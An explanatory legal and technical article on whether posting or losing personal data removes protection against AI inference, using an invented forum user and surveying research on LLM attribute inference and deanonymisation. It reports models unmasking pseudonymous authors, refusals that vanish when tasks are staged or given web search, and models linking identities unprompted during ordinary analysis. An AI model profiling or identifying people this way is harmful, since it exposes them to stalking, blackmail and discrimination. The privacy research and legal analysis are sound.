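# Does publicly exposed personal data lose protection against inference by AI models?

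## What would it mean for exposed data to lose protection?

Exposed data is personal data that others can access because the person it concerns posted it, shared it with a company, discarded it or suffered a leak. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer things from this data that the person never disclosed, such as where they live, what they earn or whether they are ill. Legal systems differ on whether exposure reduces a person's protection against these inferences. In American constitutional law, a person loses constitutional privacy in things they voluntarily give up, under the abandonment doctrine, and in information they voluntarily give to someone else, under the third-party doctrine. Data protection law in Europe and Canada instead regulates what organisations do with personal data, much of which was never secret.

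An invented case helps show what someone might give up by posting publicly. Ruth posts on a public forum under a pseudonym. Over a few months she complains about one particular tram line, describes drinking a sickly syrup and waiting an hour in a clinic for a glucose test, and uses a word for a bread roll that only people from her home town use. She never gives her name, her city or her state of health. Someone copies all the posts and asks a model about the author. The model infers her city from the tram line and her home town from the slang. The syrup and the hour's wait suggest the routine test for diabetes in pregnancy. Few women from that town live in that city, and a staff page on an employer's website lets the model identify Ruth among them.

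Each step has a real counterpart. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a forum comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Software that strips personal details from text did not reliably prevent such inferences, because it left regional slang and similar clues in place. For the last step, from attributes to a name, the paper cites an older finding that a few facts such as location, gender and date of birth single out half the US population, and notes that public voter records could supply the name. Models in 2023 already guessed such attributes correctly up to 85% of the time.

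### Where a model meets the posts

People can collect exposed data for a model, train the model on it, or run the trained model on it. Collection usually means scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters using large amounts of text, much of it scraped, and the model may memorise some passages well enough to repeat them. Running a model means giving it an input and getting an output.

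Ruth's trouble comes from the last of these. In the set-up that Staab and colleagues formalise, a snooper has a collection of texts sorted by author, adds one author's texts to a fixed prompt, and gets back a list of attributes with values, such as location Melbourne, age 47 and sex female. An off-the-shelf model is enough, so the snooper doesn't need to train one. The texts may come from a scraped forum or from leaked chat logs. Memorisation can reveal only what was in the training data, but a model can infer attributes from any text that somebody pastes in. A law that kept Ruth's posts out of every training set would therefore not protect her from this kind of inference.

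Engineers call running a model "inference", while in ordinary English and in privacy law, an inference is a fact that someone deduces from data that does not state it. *Beyond Memorization* uses both meanings in one sentence of its abstract, where models "infer personal attributes from text given at inference time". Staufer (2025) also uses both in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, writing that models can infer traits from word choice and phrasing, and defining personal data in a model as associations "recoverable through inference", meaning by running the model. A statute that restricted "inference" without defining it could cover every use of a chatbot or only the deduction about Ruth's pregnancy. Deduction is the sense that matters for privacy, and "running a model" is a clearer name for the other sense.

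### What Ruth might have lost

"Losing protection" can refer to at least four different things: the words Ruth posted, the fact inferred from them, her identity, and her right to object to a later use.

Her claim to the words is the weakest. She put them on a public forum, and anyone may read that her tram was late.

The pregnancy is different because it appears in no post, and it might not even be true. Doctors also order glucose tests for people who are not pregnant, and Staufer notes that models may make up inaccurate attributes when they have little context. It is hard to see how Ruth could have exposed something false. If the inference is right, though, a defender of the exposure rule can reasonably reply that a midwife reading the thread would have guessed, and that publishing the premises amounts to publishing the conclusion. Much of the dispute over AI and exposed data is about whether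 that reply still holds when reaching the conclusion takes a patient expert, or a machine that can do the same for every user of the forum at once.

Ruth's identity is the only thing she actively withheld, by using a pseudonym. Deanonymisation, finding the real person behind such an account, also makes the other facts about her more useful to others. Her pregnancy is of little use to anybody while she is an unnamed commuter, but it could interest her employer once it is linked to her name.

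Ruth can keep her right to object to a later use even after she has lost every other protection. Suppose she had posted under her own name and announced the pregnancy herself. She might still want to stop a lender from using it to score her three years later, and a legal system could give her that power without treating the pregnancy as secret.

### What makes a government act a search

The American doctrines about exposure belong to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A court first asks whether the government conducted a search, and only then whether the search was reasonable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's research arm, a search occurs when the government obtains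 information by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. A search ordinarily requires a warrant backed by probable cause. If there was no search or seizure, the Amendment does not require the police to have a warrant or even a reason. Arguments about exposure nearly always concern the first step, so they can decide whether the Amendment protects the data at all. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), for instance, decided only that police had conducted a search when they obtained a man's phone location records from Google, and left the question of reasonableness to a lower court.

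The second kind of search goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth from which Katz phoned in betting information. The appeals court found no violation because the agents had not physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". It added that the Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even at home, but may protect what a person "seeks to preserve as private, even in an area accessible to the public". The Court later relied on the idea of knowing exposure to deny protection to dialled phone numbers and to cheques and deposit slips, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* recounts.

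The government had pointed out that Katz was visible inside the booth because it was partly glass. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that he had gone in to shut out "the uninvited ear", not the "intruding eye". He had exposed his appearance but not his words. This distinction gives some support to Ruth, because she never stated her condition in the words she exposed.

Courts now use the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in the case. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Ruth's pseudonym is evidence that she expected her name to stay private. The text of her posts is harder to defend under the first part, because Harlan thought that statements a person leaves in the "plain view" of outsiders show no intention to keep them private. For her pregnancy, the second part is the difficult one.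 It depends on what society accepts, and a case about a phone booth gives little guidance on that.

Later law recognises that exposure can be partial. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called in a federal drug agent, who took the bags out again and tested the powder without a warrant. The Court allowed both acts because the agent learned nothing from taking the bags out that the employees had not already learned, and the chemical test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, "and no other arguably 'private' fact". A pregnancy is plainly the sort of private fact that the test could not reveal. The Court also drew on *Walter v. United States* (1980), in which a private party had opened a misdirected carton of films and FBI agents then watched them on a projector. Two Justices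 in that case reasoned that before the screening "one could only draw inferences about what was on the films", so the screening was a separate search. Opening the carton had only partly frustrated the sender's expectation of privacy, and the rest of that expectation was still protected.

None of these cases quite covers Ruth's situation. Katz's conversation and the contents of the films stayed hidden until agents used a device to access them. A model that reads a public forum accesses nothing hidden and adds only reasoning. If anything, *Walter* treats drawing inferences as something that happens before a search begins.

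According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with the majority's reasoning, because he finds no basis for the *Katz* test in the Constitution's text or history. He would ask whether the data were the person's own "papers or effects" and whether the government searched them. On that approach, Ruth's posts might count as her papers even though others can read them, but it is harder to argue that the word "pregnant" in a model's output, on somebody else's computer, is hers.

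### Giving up a right and never having one

Saying that Ruth lost her privacy when she posted can mean that she had a right to privacy and chose to give it up (waiver), or that she never had that right. Who has to prove what depends on which meaning applies.

American courts set a high bar for waiver. In a 1938 case about the right to a lawyer, Justice Black defined it as "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Johnson v. Zerbst*). Abandonment here means dropping a right on purpose, whereas the abandonment doctrine is about things that people leave behind. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the definition in *Brookhart v. Janis*, a case about a defendant who had no chance to cross-examine an accuser, and added that courts presume against waiver and that it must be clearly established. Ruth waived nothing by that standard, because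 complaining about a tram doesn't show that she knew she had a right against this kind of deduction or that she meant to give it up.

*Katz* requires much less. If Ruth had no reasonable expectation of privacy, she has no right to waive, so the presumption in her favour never applies. In the Court's sentence, "knowingly" refers to the act of exposing. Someone can knowingly publish a post without knowing what it reveals or what rights are at stake.

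Lawyers blur the distinction between the two. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that the defendant had lost his expectation of privacy, and with it his right to complain of a search, by authorising Google to collect his location. That sounds like waiver, but the government did not take on the burden of proving one. The Court rejected the argument as applied to phone location data.

Consent is a middle position. A person who consents to a search keeps the right but permits the intrusion, which makes the search lawful. Kerr defends the third-party doctrine in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* by calling it "a consent rule disguised as an application of" the *Katz* test, and thinks it is awkward in form rather than in function. Treating exposure as consent could also help Ruth, because consent has a scope. She let strangers read about her commute, but arguably did not permit them to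 infer her medical condition. She could not make that argument if she never had a right, because there would be no permission to limit.

### Whom the rules bind

All of this concerns governments. *Jacobsen* adopts the words "wholly inapplicable" to describe the Fourth Amendment's relation to a search by a private individual who is not acting as the government's agent or with an official's participation or knowledge. The Federal Express employees in that case could not violate the Amendment, even if their search was unreasonable. If an advertiser, a landlord or a former boyfriend runs a model on Ruth's posts, no Fourth Amendment question arises.

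Protection against companies and other people has to come from law outside the U.S. Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Katz* that protection of a person's "right to be let alone by other people" was left largely to the states. The states provide it through statutes and torts, which are civil wrongs for which one person can sue another. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly and covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Congress has also passed the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when email, phone and cloud providers may disclose customers' data. A possible gap in constitutional protection was one reason for the Act, and the Congressional Research Service quotes a concern in a Senate report that data in a third party's computer "may be subject to no constitutional privacy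 protection".

A Fourth Amendment doctrine therefore cannot by itself defeat Ruth's claim against a company. A ruling that police may read her forum without a warrant does not determine whether a data broker broke a state statute by selling a profile of her.

Fourth Amendment reasoning is still borrowed for disputes with private companies. Leahy argues in *The ground shifts* that *Chatrie* undercuts the consent model behind most data governance law, because if using a phone is not agreement to government surveillance, companies cannot rely on consent as heavily as they do. This goes well beyond the holding, which concerned police conduct and did not address users' agreements with companies. Leahy, whose organisation promotes model statutes on the subject, concedes that the Amendment places no fiduciary duties on those who hold data and that legislatures would have to create them. The same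 reasoning can also hurt Ruth. A company she sues may use the language of *Katz* to argue that nobody reasonably expects privacy on a public forum, even where the tort or statute she relies on sets a different test. A judge may find that persuasive, but the Fourth Amendment does not require the judge to accept it.

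## What can AI models work out from what people have made public?

Whether Ruth could reasonably expect her posts not to reveal her secrets depends partly on what a stranger can infer from them with a model. In 2023, models could mostly infer attributes, such as a city or an age range. By late 2026, the strongest models can often identify who wrote a single text if that person has written a lot online, and models that search the web can find people through what employers and universities publish about them. Error rates still matter a lot when someone runs these models on thousands of strangers.

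### How public posts reach a model

Developers scrape public posts for training, but they don't let outsiders see the leading models' training sets, so researchers have to guess what they contain. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, suspect that most training sets include Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but not LinkedIn profiles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave recent Reddit comments, without the usernames, to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The model named the right account for 79% of comments in a community about the C++ programming language and for 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers see this difference as a hint about the training data, and suggest that developers may have favoured programming forums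 because such text helps models write code.

Some platforms also use their users' posts in their own AI features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, reviewed the privacy policies and AI disclosures of ten large social media platforms and apps with built-in AI search or assistants. Half of them explicitly used content people had published for those features. Most offered a privacy mode and some form of deletion, but the platforms often kept public data their systems had already retrieved. In some incidents, AI search tools continued to show profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

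A model can also search the web while it answers, which lets it use posts it was never trained on. Chen and colleagues gave several models the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about four facts per person, none of them correct. With search, it produced about eight, of which 71% were correct.

Developers can train a model to refuse such requests. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that Google's models refused about 10% of requests to infer personal attributes, Anthropic's about 3% and Meta's none. Some of Google's refusals probably had little to do with privacy, because the comments mentioned subjects such as domestic violence. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that refusals depend heavily on how a request reaches the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, refused 70% of requests for a profile when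 it had no web search, and none when it had search and extended reasoning. It refused every request in its own research mode, but only 3% when the researchers' software gave it the task in stages. Desai and colleagues report that, in late 2026, models still rarely refuse to name the author of a text.

### Remembering a fact and deducing one

Memorisation, unlike inference, is limited to what the training data contained. Larger models memorise more, and a passage is more likely to be memorised the more often it appears in that data. Makhlouf, Marquez and Basyoni (2026) found this pattern again in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, which compared four kinds of attack. They advise developers to cut repeated personal details from training data. That could stop a model from repeating a phone number that Ruth had once published, but it would not stop a model from inferring her pregnancy.

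Naming a text's author combines recall with inference. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude could not have memorised the passage, but it had years of Piper's published work to compare it with. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence of inference, because the model may have memorised the book.

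To measure how much this familiarity matters, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew various writers, and separately gave it texts that had appeared online after its release. It named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all.

So training does affect whether a model can name Ruth. If she also writes a gardening column under her own name, a model trained on the columns might recognise the forum posts as hers. If she has published nothing under her name, a model without web search will probably fail to identify her, as Claude did with friends of Piper's who had little public writing.

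### From posts to attributes

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of attribute inference in 2023. They took 520 random public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and tested nine models on age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases, while the models got only the text. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. GPT-4 did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as the human labellers and worked 240 times as fast.

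They also checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. The labels used to measure accuracy were the researchers' own deductions, which no Reddit user confirmed, and the test counted only those they were at least "quite certain" of. The accuracy figure therefore measures how often a model agrees with a careful human when that person was confident of the answer, not how often it is right about a random user. The eight attributes tested did not include health, religion or politics.

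Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, had better labels for age and sex, because they used 208 real Reddit users who had stated one or the other in the tag beside their username. They removed comments that directly gave the answer away. With GPT-4o, the simple method from 2023 was right 92% of the time. Their own program, which also records the posts behind each guess, was right 85% of the time. So the 2023 method also does well when its guesses are checked against what users said about themselves, not just against researchers' guesses.

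The evidence for a guess usually came from very few posts. For a typical user, the program cited about 3% of the posts. A model could recover the attribute from those posts alone 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Ruth might therefore have revealed an attribute in five comments out of two hundred.

Photographs add clues, such as a map in the corner of a delivery screenshot. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 50 invented users, 500 posts and 1,569 images, based on patterns in 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. In 63% of the leaks, the attribute could be inferred only by combining several posts, as with Ruth's identity. The researchers planned the leaks, so that share describes their test, not social media at large. They scored each guess by how specific it was and how sensitive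 the fact was, so a street address counted for more than a city. Software that formed hypotheses and checked them against other posts scored 0.55 out of 1, against 0.44 for the best simpler method, and its advantage was largest on leaks that required several posts.

### From posts to a name

Researchers use recall and precision to measure how well a model identifies people. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the model identifies correctly. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct, excluding cases where it declines to answer. A model that often declines to answer can have high precision and low recall.

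Lermen and colleagues studied 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's activity, the researchers had names, web addresses and other direct identifiers removed, and a model with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly (67% recall) and 25 wrongly (90% precision), and gave no answer for nearly all the others. The process cost $1 to $4 per person.

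In a separate test without web search, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The models found 45.1% of them at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for a classical method adapted from the one Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. The classical method needs structured data, such as ratings or job titles, whereas a model can work from whatever people write. Much of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates, since ranking candidates by similarity alone found only 4.4% of the people at the same precision.

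People who are actually hiding their identities are harder to study because nobody has a list of the right answers. Lermen and colleagues came closest by using interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, which Anthropic had published with some details redacted. They tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The model named 11, and when the researchers checked by hand, 9 of the names seemed right and 2 conflicted with the transcript.

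The Hacker News users had all publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they may have been careless in their other posts too. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high for people who take more care. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary accounts, since the model should decline to guess when it is unsure, whoever the target is. That seems less certain, because everyone in the main test had a LinkedIn profile to find, and any name the model gives for a forum user who has left no trace elsewhere will be wrong.

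Lermen and colleagues argue that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but more cheaply. They do not claim that models outdo the investigator, but they think pseudonymous users have lost the "practical obscurity" that used to protect them, meaning the cost of finding them. If they are right, it is still fair to compare a model with the midwife who could have guessed Ruth's condition, though she never had time to read the whole forum.

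Later results cast some doubt on that comparison. When Chen and colleagues built software to profile their 30 computer scientists, the version that used GPT-4o found about 70 facts per person in five minutes. Of these, 92% were correct, which left about five false ones per person. Human experts found about 15 in eighteen minutes, all correct. The researchers put the software's cost at under $3 a person. Academics are easy targets, though, because so much about them is public.

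Desai and colleagues went further by testing models without web access. They used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Given one review and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, did so 49% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested whose parameters anyone can download, did so 5% of the time. A close colleague might recognise a reviewer's style, but an investigator probably could not do this for thousands of strangers, however much they were paid.

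Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for accounts that had posted more than 500 times in the past year. A username may not reveal who the person is. The finding would be more worrying for someone who keeps a second account for a private subject, but the researchers did not test that case.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate what models already know from what they look up. They generated 822 interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves by name on Reddit. Three models with downloadable parameters identified 15% to 28% of the people without any search. The five best set-ups with search identified 47% to 48%. When the right name appeared in a search result, the model picked it 91% of the time, so the main difficulty is finding the right page.

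People in data released long ago can also become easier to identify. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one user out of 1,000 in the old Netflix data from just two ratings, with some errors added. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and the classical method 56%, although Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method. They also took 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A model with web search identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. This linked their names to searches about illness or debt that had been listed only under a number for twenty years.

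AI models can also identify people without being asked to. In a further test, Ko and colleagues gave models an ordinary analysis task over two sets of records, one anonymous and one with names. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

### What a 90% accurate guess is worth

Suppose that a company runs a model on 10,000 forum users to find those with a trait that 2% of people have. The model is right 90% of the time, both about people who have the trait and about people who do not. Of the 200 who have it, the model flags 180. Of the 9,800 who do not, it wrongly flags 980. The chance that a flagged person has the trait is therefore

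180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 16%.

About five in six people on the company's list do not have the trait. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of the users, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when a trait is rare. The rate of false alarms matters far more. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the people without the trait instead of 10%, it would produce 98 false alarms, and 65% of the people it flagged would have the trait.

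This helps Ruth less than it might seem, because pregnancy is much more common among people who describe drinking a sickly syrup and waiting an hour at a clinic than among forum users as a whole. The 980 wrongly flagged people have a different complaint, because a company now believes something false about them rather than having learned a secret.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether people who reach a chatbot through an anonymising service can be re-identified by comparing their new conversations with earlier ones from known users. The method re-identified 50% to 75% of users in a pool of about 30 who were mostly coding, and up to 10% in general pools of 500 to 1,500. It was allowed to match up to 10% of outsiders by mistake, so in the large pools, with as many outsiders as known users, there could be as many false matches as true ones.

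A snooper can avoid many wrong answers by keeping only the confident ones. In Desai and colleagues' tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. Wen and Li found that six set-ups reached 89% to 97% precision on answers the models marked as high-confidence. This suits a stalker or blackmailer, who needs to be sure about a few victims but doesn't need a complete list.

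How well the method works when very few users have a match is less clear. Lermen and colleagues calculate that it would still identify at least 9% of the Reddit users who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one. That would require the model to wrongly name only about one in a million of the users without a match. The test included about 5,000 such users. A single false alarm among them would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%, so there must have been none, but 5,000 people are far too few to establish a rate of one in a million. They call their broader claim a conjecture, and that label seems right.

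Models that guess wrong often name another real person. In Wen and Li's test, when the right name was in the search results but the model didn't choose it, the model named another specific person 82% of the time. When Piper tested Claude on a friend's messages from a private chat channel, it failed to name the friend but guessed two other people from the channel, one of them Piper. Models that named Piper correctly often gave nonsensical explanations, so someone who wants to dispute a guess may learn little from the model's reasons.

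### What defences achieve

The simplest defence is to mask names, places and dates before posting. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, after software had tried to remove every mention of a place. Masking helped most where people had stated the fact outright and hardly at all in the hardest cases.

Rewriting text with a model protects it better, though unevenly. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Reddit-style texts. Without any defence, a model inferred attributes correctly 65% of the time. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced this to 61% and masking to 41%. The paper's own method, which removes clues that the writer does not need to make the point, reduced it to 35% while keeping most of the text intact. With this method, accuracy fell from 59%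 to 10% on location but only from 89% to 73% on sex, and it did not fall on income.

Wen and Li tested defences against identification by name on 143 interviews. At least one model had already identified the interviewee in each, which is why the identification rate without defences is so high.

| Defence | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
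| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing the passages most likely to identify the person | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leaving the text alone and instructing the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

These figures are averages, and someone determined to identify a person can try several models. After masking, at least one model still identified 85% of the people. False details protected people better than masking, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Ruth would also have to give false details about her tram, which would defeat the purpose of her complaint.

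The privacy instruction has the best figure in the table, but it is also the easiest to bypass, because anyone running a downloadable model can leave it out. In 37% of the cases where the models followed the instruction and withheld the name, they had already found it during their search. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction suppressed identification but also made the models worse at the legitimate task.

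*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that rewrites a post and adds a short string to the end to push a model into refusing. Together, these changes cut inference accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on models with downloadable parameters. Finding the string requires seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so only the rewriting is available for closed models. A snooper who notices the string can presumably delete it.

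Khan and colleagues' finding about the 3% of posts suggests that people with long posting histories could save effort by finding and editing only the few posts that reveal an attribute. When they removed the posts their program had cited, its accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number at random. This approach works only on copies the person still controls. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old writing does not remove it from models that have already learned from it, and that having an AI rewrite new text only partly hides the author, because the subject matter still gives clues.

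Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect scraping. They doubt that AI developers will catch this kind of misuse, because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

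## Is posting or losing data the same as abandoning it?

Courts developed the abandonment doctrine in cases about rubbish, briefcases and cars, which the police could take and examine without a warrant once the owner had given them up. If the doctrine also covers forum posts and leaked files, Ruth's claim to protection is weak, because someone who abandons a thing usually gives up everything in it, including what they have forgotten or never knew was there.

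### From the wastebasket to the kerb

In *Abel v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a spy whom immigration officers had arrested in his hotel room. Abel packed, threw some things into the wastepaper basket, paid his bill and left. An FBI agent then searched the room without a warrant and found in the basket a hollowed-out pencil and a block of wood with a cipher pad inside. The Court upheld the search because the hotel had regained control of the room and its managers had consented. It also found nothing unlawful in the government's taking the objects, because Abel had thrown them away, which made them *bona vacantia*, or goods without an owner. Someone had hidden the pad inside the wood, but the Court did not ask whether Abel meant to give up the pad's secrets when he threw the block away.

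The U.S. Supreme Court's later case about rubbish, *California v. Greenwood* (1988), concerned bags left at the kerb that contained evidence of drug use. The Court noted that "animals, children, scavengers, snoops" and anyone else could get at such bags, and that the owners had put them out for a collector, who might have searched them or let the police do so. In a dissent joined by Justice Marshall, Justice Brennan called going through another person's rubbish "contrary to commonly accepted notions of civilized behavior", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court rules trash can become evidence once it is put outside*.

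Lower courts often cite *Greenwood* as an abandonment case. But in *United States v. H Hedrick*, a federal appeals court pointed out that the Supreme Court had chosen not to rely on abandonment in *Greenwood*, and it doubted whether the abandonment approach to rubbish was still sound. Abandonment and exposure can lead to different results, because a court that relies on abandonment has to decide what the owner meant to give up, while a court that relies on exposure only has to decide who could reach the thing.

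The case for letting the police search rubbish is mostly practical. The Court wrote in *Greenwood* that officers cannot reasonably be expected to "avert their eyes" from evidence of crime that any member of the public could have seen. It would be odd to bar police from opening a bag that any passer-by could open. Owners can shred or burn what they don't want anyone to see. Because courts judge intent from outward conduct, an officer can apply the rule on the spot without knowing what the owner was thinking.

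### A phone in the bushes

This reasoning is harder to apply to phones, because a person can drop one in a second and it may hold ten years of messages, photographs and medical information. The fullest treatment is *United States of America v. Dontae Lamont Hunt* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oregon. Hunt was talking on an iPhone in a car park when a gunman shot him five times, and he dropped the phone. His girlfriend arranged to get him to hospital and took his satchel, but she left the phone near some shrubs, where the police found it. They kept it as evidence, and nobody claimed it. More than two years later, federal agents investigating Hunt for drug dealing got a warrant to search it, and prosecutors used the contents to help convict him.

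The trial judge held that Hunt had abandoned the phone and therefore could not challenge the search, but the appeals court disagreed. It looked for "words, acts or other objective indications" that he had given up his expectation of privacy, and found that he had fled to get medical help. The government replied that Hunt had never asked the police for the phone. The court thought this was important evidence of intent, but saw no sign that he knew where the phone was. He said he could not remember the shooting. The police had given him a receipt for a white iPhone they took from him at the hospital, but none for the black one. He could also have assumed that a stranger had picked it up.

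The judges kept the abandonment doctrine for phones, but they told courts to consider the device and its data separately, because a person might mean to give up the device but not the data. They compared a phone to a house key, since someone who loses a key doesn't mean to invite the public to rummage through the house. The comparison draws on a book by Kerr, the defender of the third-party doctrine. As an example of owners who had given up both device and data, the judges cited *United States v. Fisher*, in which two defendants hid a phone and two hard drives in an attic and then sold the house with the devices still there.

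Hunt still lost. The agents had a warrant, so he could only object that the police had kept the phone too long, and the court thought the delay had harmed him little because he had never tried to get the phone back. The part of the decision that matters most for exposed data also remains untested. Hunt had not abandoned even the device, so the judges did not have to decide whether someone who abandons a phone can keep a claim to its data.

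In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), five organisations supporting Hunt asked the court for a broader rule, under which abandonment never applies to data on a phone. They argued that people often lose phones without losing the data. Phones do differ from rubbish in this respect, because someone who throws away a phone may still have every message in a backup, unlike someone who throws away a letter. *Fisher* suggests why the judges refused to go so far. Selling a house with one's hard drives knowingly left inside does look like giving up the files.

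Less than two months earlier, another federal appeals court had treated a phone much like a briefcase. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Morgan* (2025), agents investigating cocaine smuggling found two phones near Morgan, who said both were his and then invoked his rights to silence and a lawyer. An agent still asked again whose phones they were, saying she only needed to know in case she had to return them. This time he claimed only one. Agents later searched the other without a warrant. Two of the three judges held that Morgan had given up the phone's contents by disowning it, even though the agent should have stopped questioning him. They did not consider the data separately from the phone. Judge Rosenbaum dissented, mainly because the agent had implied that Morgan's answer would not be used against him.

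The two decisions may be easier to reconcile than they look. A person who says "that phone isn't mine" disowns the files along with the handset, so a judge who considered the files separately could still reach the same result. But Morgan wanted to avoid being connected with his messages, and hardly wanted anyone to read them. People post under pseudonyms for the same reason. If an officer asked Ruth whether the forum account was hers and she said no, she could lose protection for the private messages in it under the reasoning in *Morgan*.

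### DNA on a straw

Agents could read the messages on Hunt's phone once they got into it, but police have to use a laboratory to extract information from the DNA on a discarded cup. That makes discarded DNA the closest precedent for inference by a model.

In *Reclaiming "Abandoned" DNA* (2006), the law professor Elizabeth Joh criticised applying the abandonment doctrine to DNA. She argued that people cannot avoid shedding skin, hair and saliva wherever they go, so it makes little sense to treat them as having chosen to give up their genetic information. Courts have mostly been unpersuaded. In *Raynor v. State* (2014), a suspect refused to give the police a DNA sample, and officers later swabbed the sweat he had left on a chair during an interview. Maryland's highest court held, by four votes to three, that testing the sample only to identify him was not a search, even though Raynor had not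 discarded anything and had made clear that he did not want to give up his DNA.

In the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa vs. Jerry Lynn Burns* (2023), relatives' DNA had led police investigating a 1979 murder to three brothers. Officers sat in the booth next to one brother, Jerry Burns, at a Pizza Ranch restaurant and took his used straw after he left. The laboratory tested the straw and could not rule him out as the source of DNA on the victim's dress. The police then got a warrant to swab his mouth, and the swab matched the DNA on the dress. The laboratory expected such a match in fewer than one in 100 billion unrelated people.

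Burns more or less conceded that he had abandoned the straw, but he argued that the DNA on it was different because nobody in the restaurant could see it and nobody could read it without special equipment. The court answered that the same is true of DNA a rapist leaves at a crime scene, and of most fingerprints. Burns also argued, much as Joh had, that people shed DNA involuntarily. The majority said it had to decide about only one straw, which he had put in his own mouth and could have taken home. EFF, a digital rights group, had argued for a high bar even when a person voluntarily discards the object. Two of the seven judges dissented. According to Penquite (2023), in *Analyzing DNA voluntarily abandoned in public is not a search*, they were concerned about how intimate DNA is and whether anyone can abandon it in public.

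Finally, he argued that DNA can reveal things such as a predisposition to disease. The court did not deny this, but replied that this test had shown only that the donor was male and might be the person whose DNA was on the dress. It expressly left open whether the case would have come out differently if the police had catalogued his health risks. Iowa's legislature had already made a similar distinction. State law forbids genetic testing without written consent, except when police are trying to identify someone in a criminal investigation.

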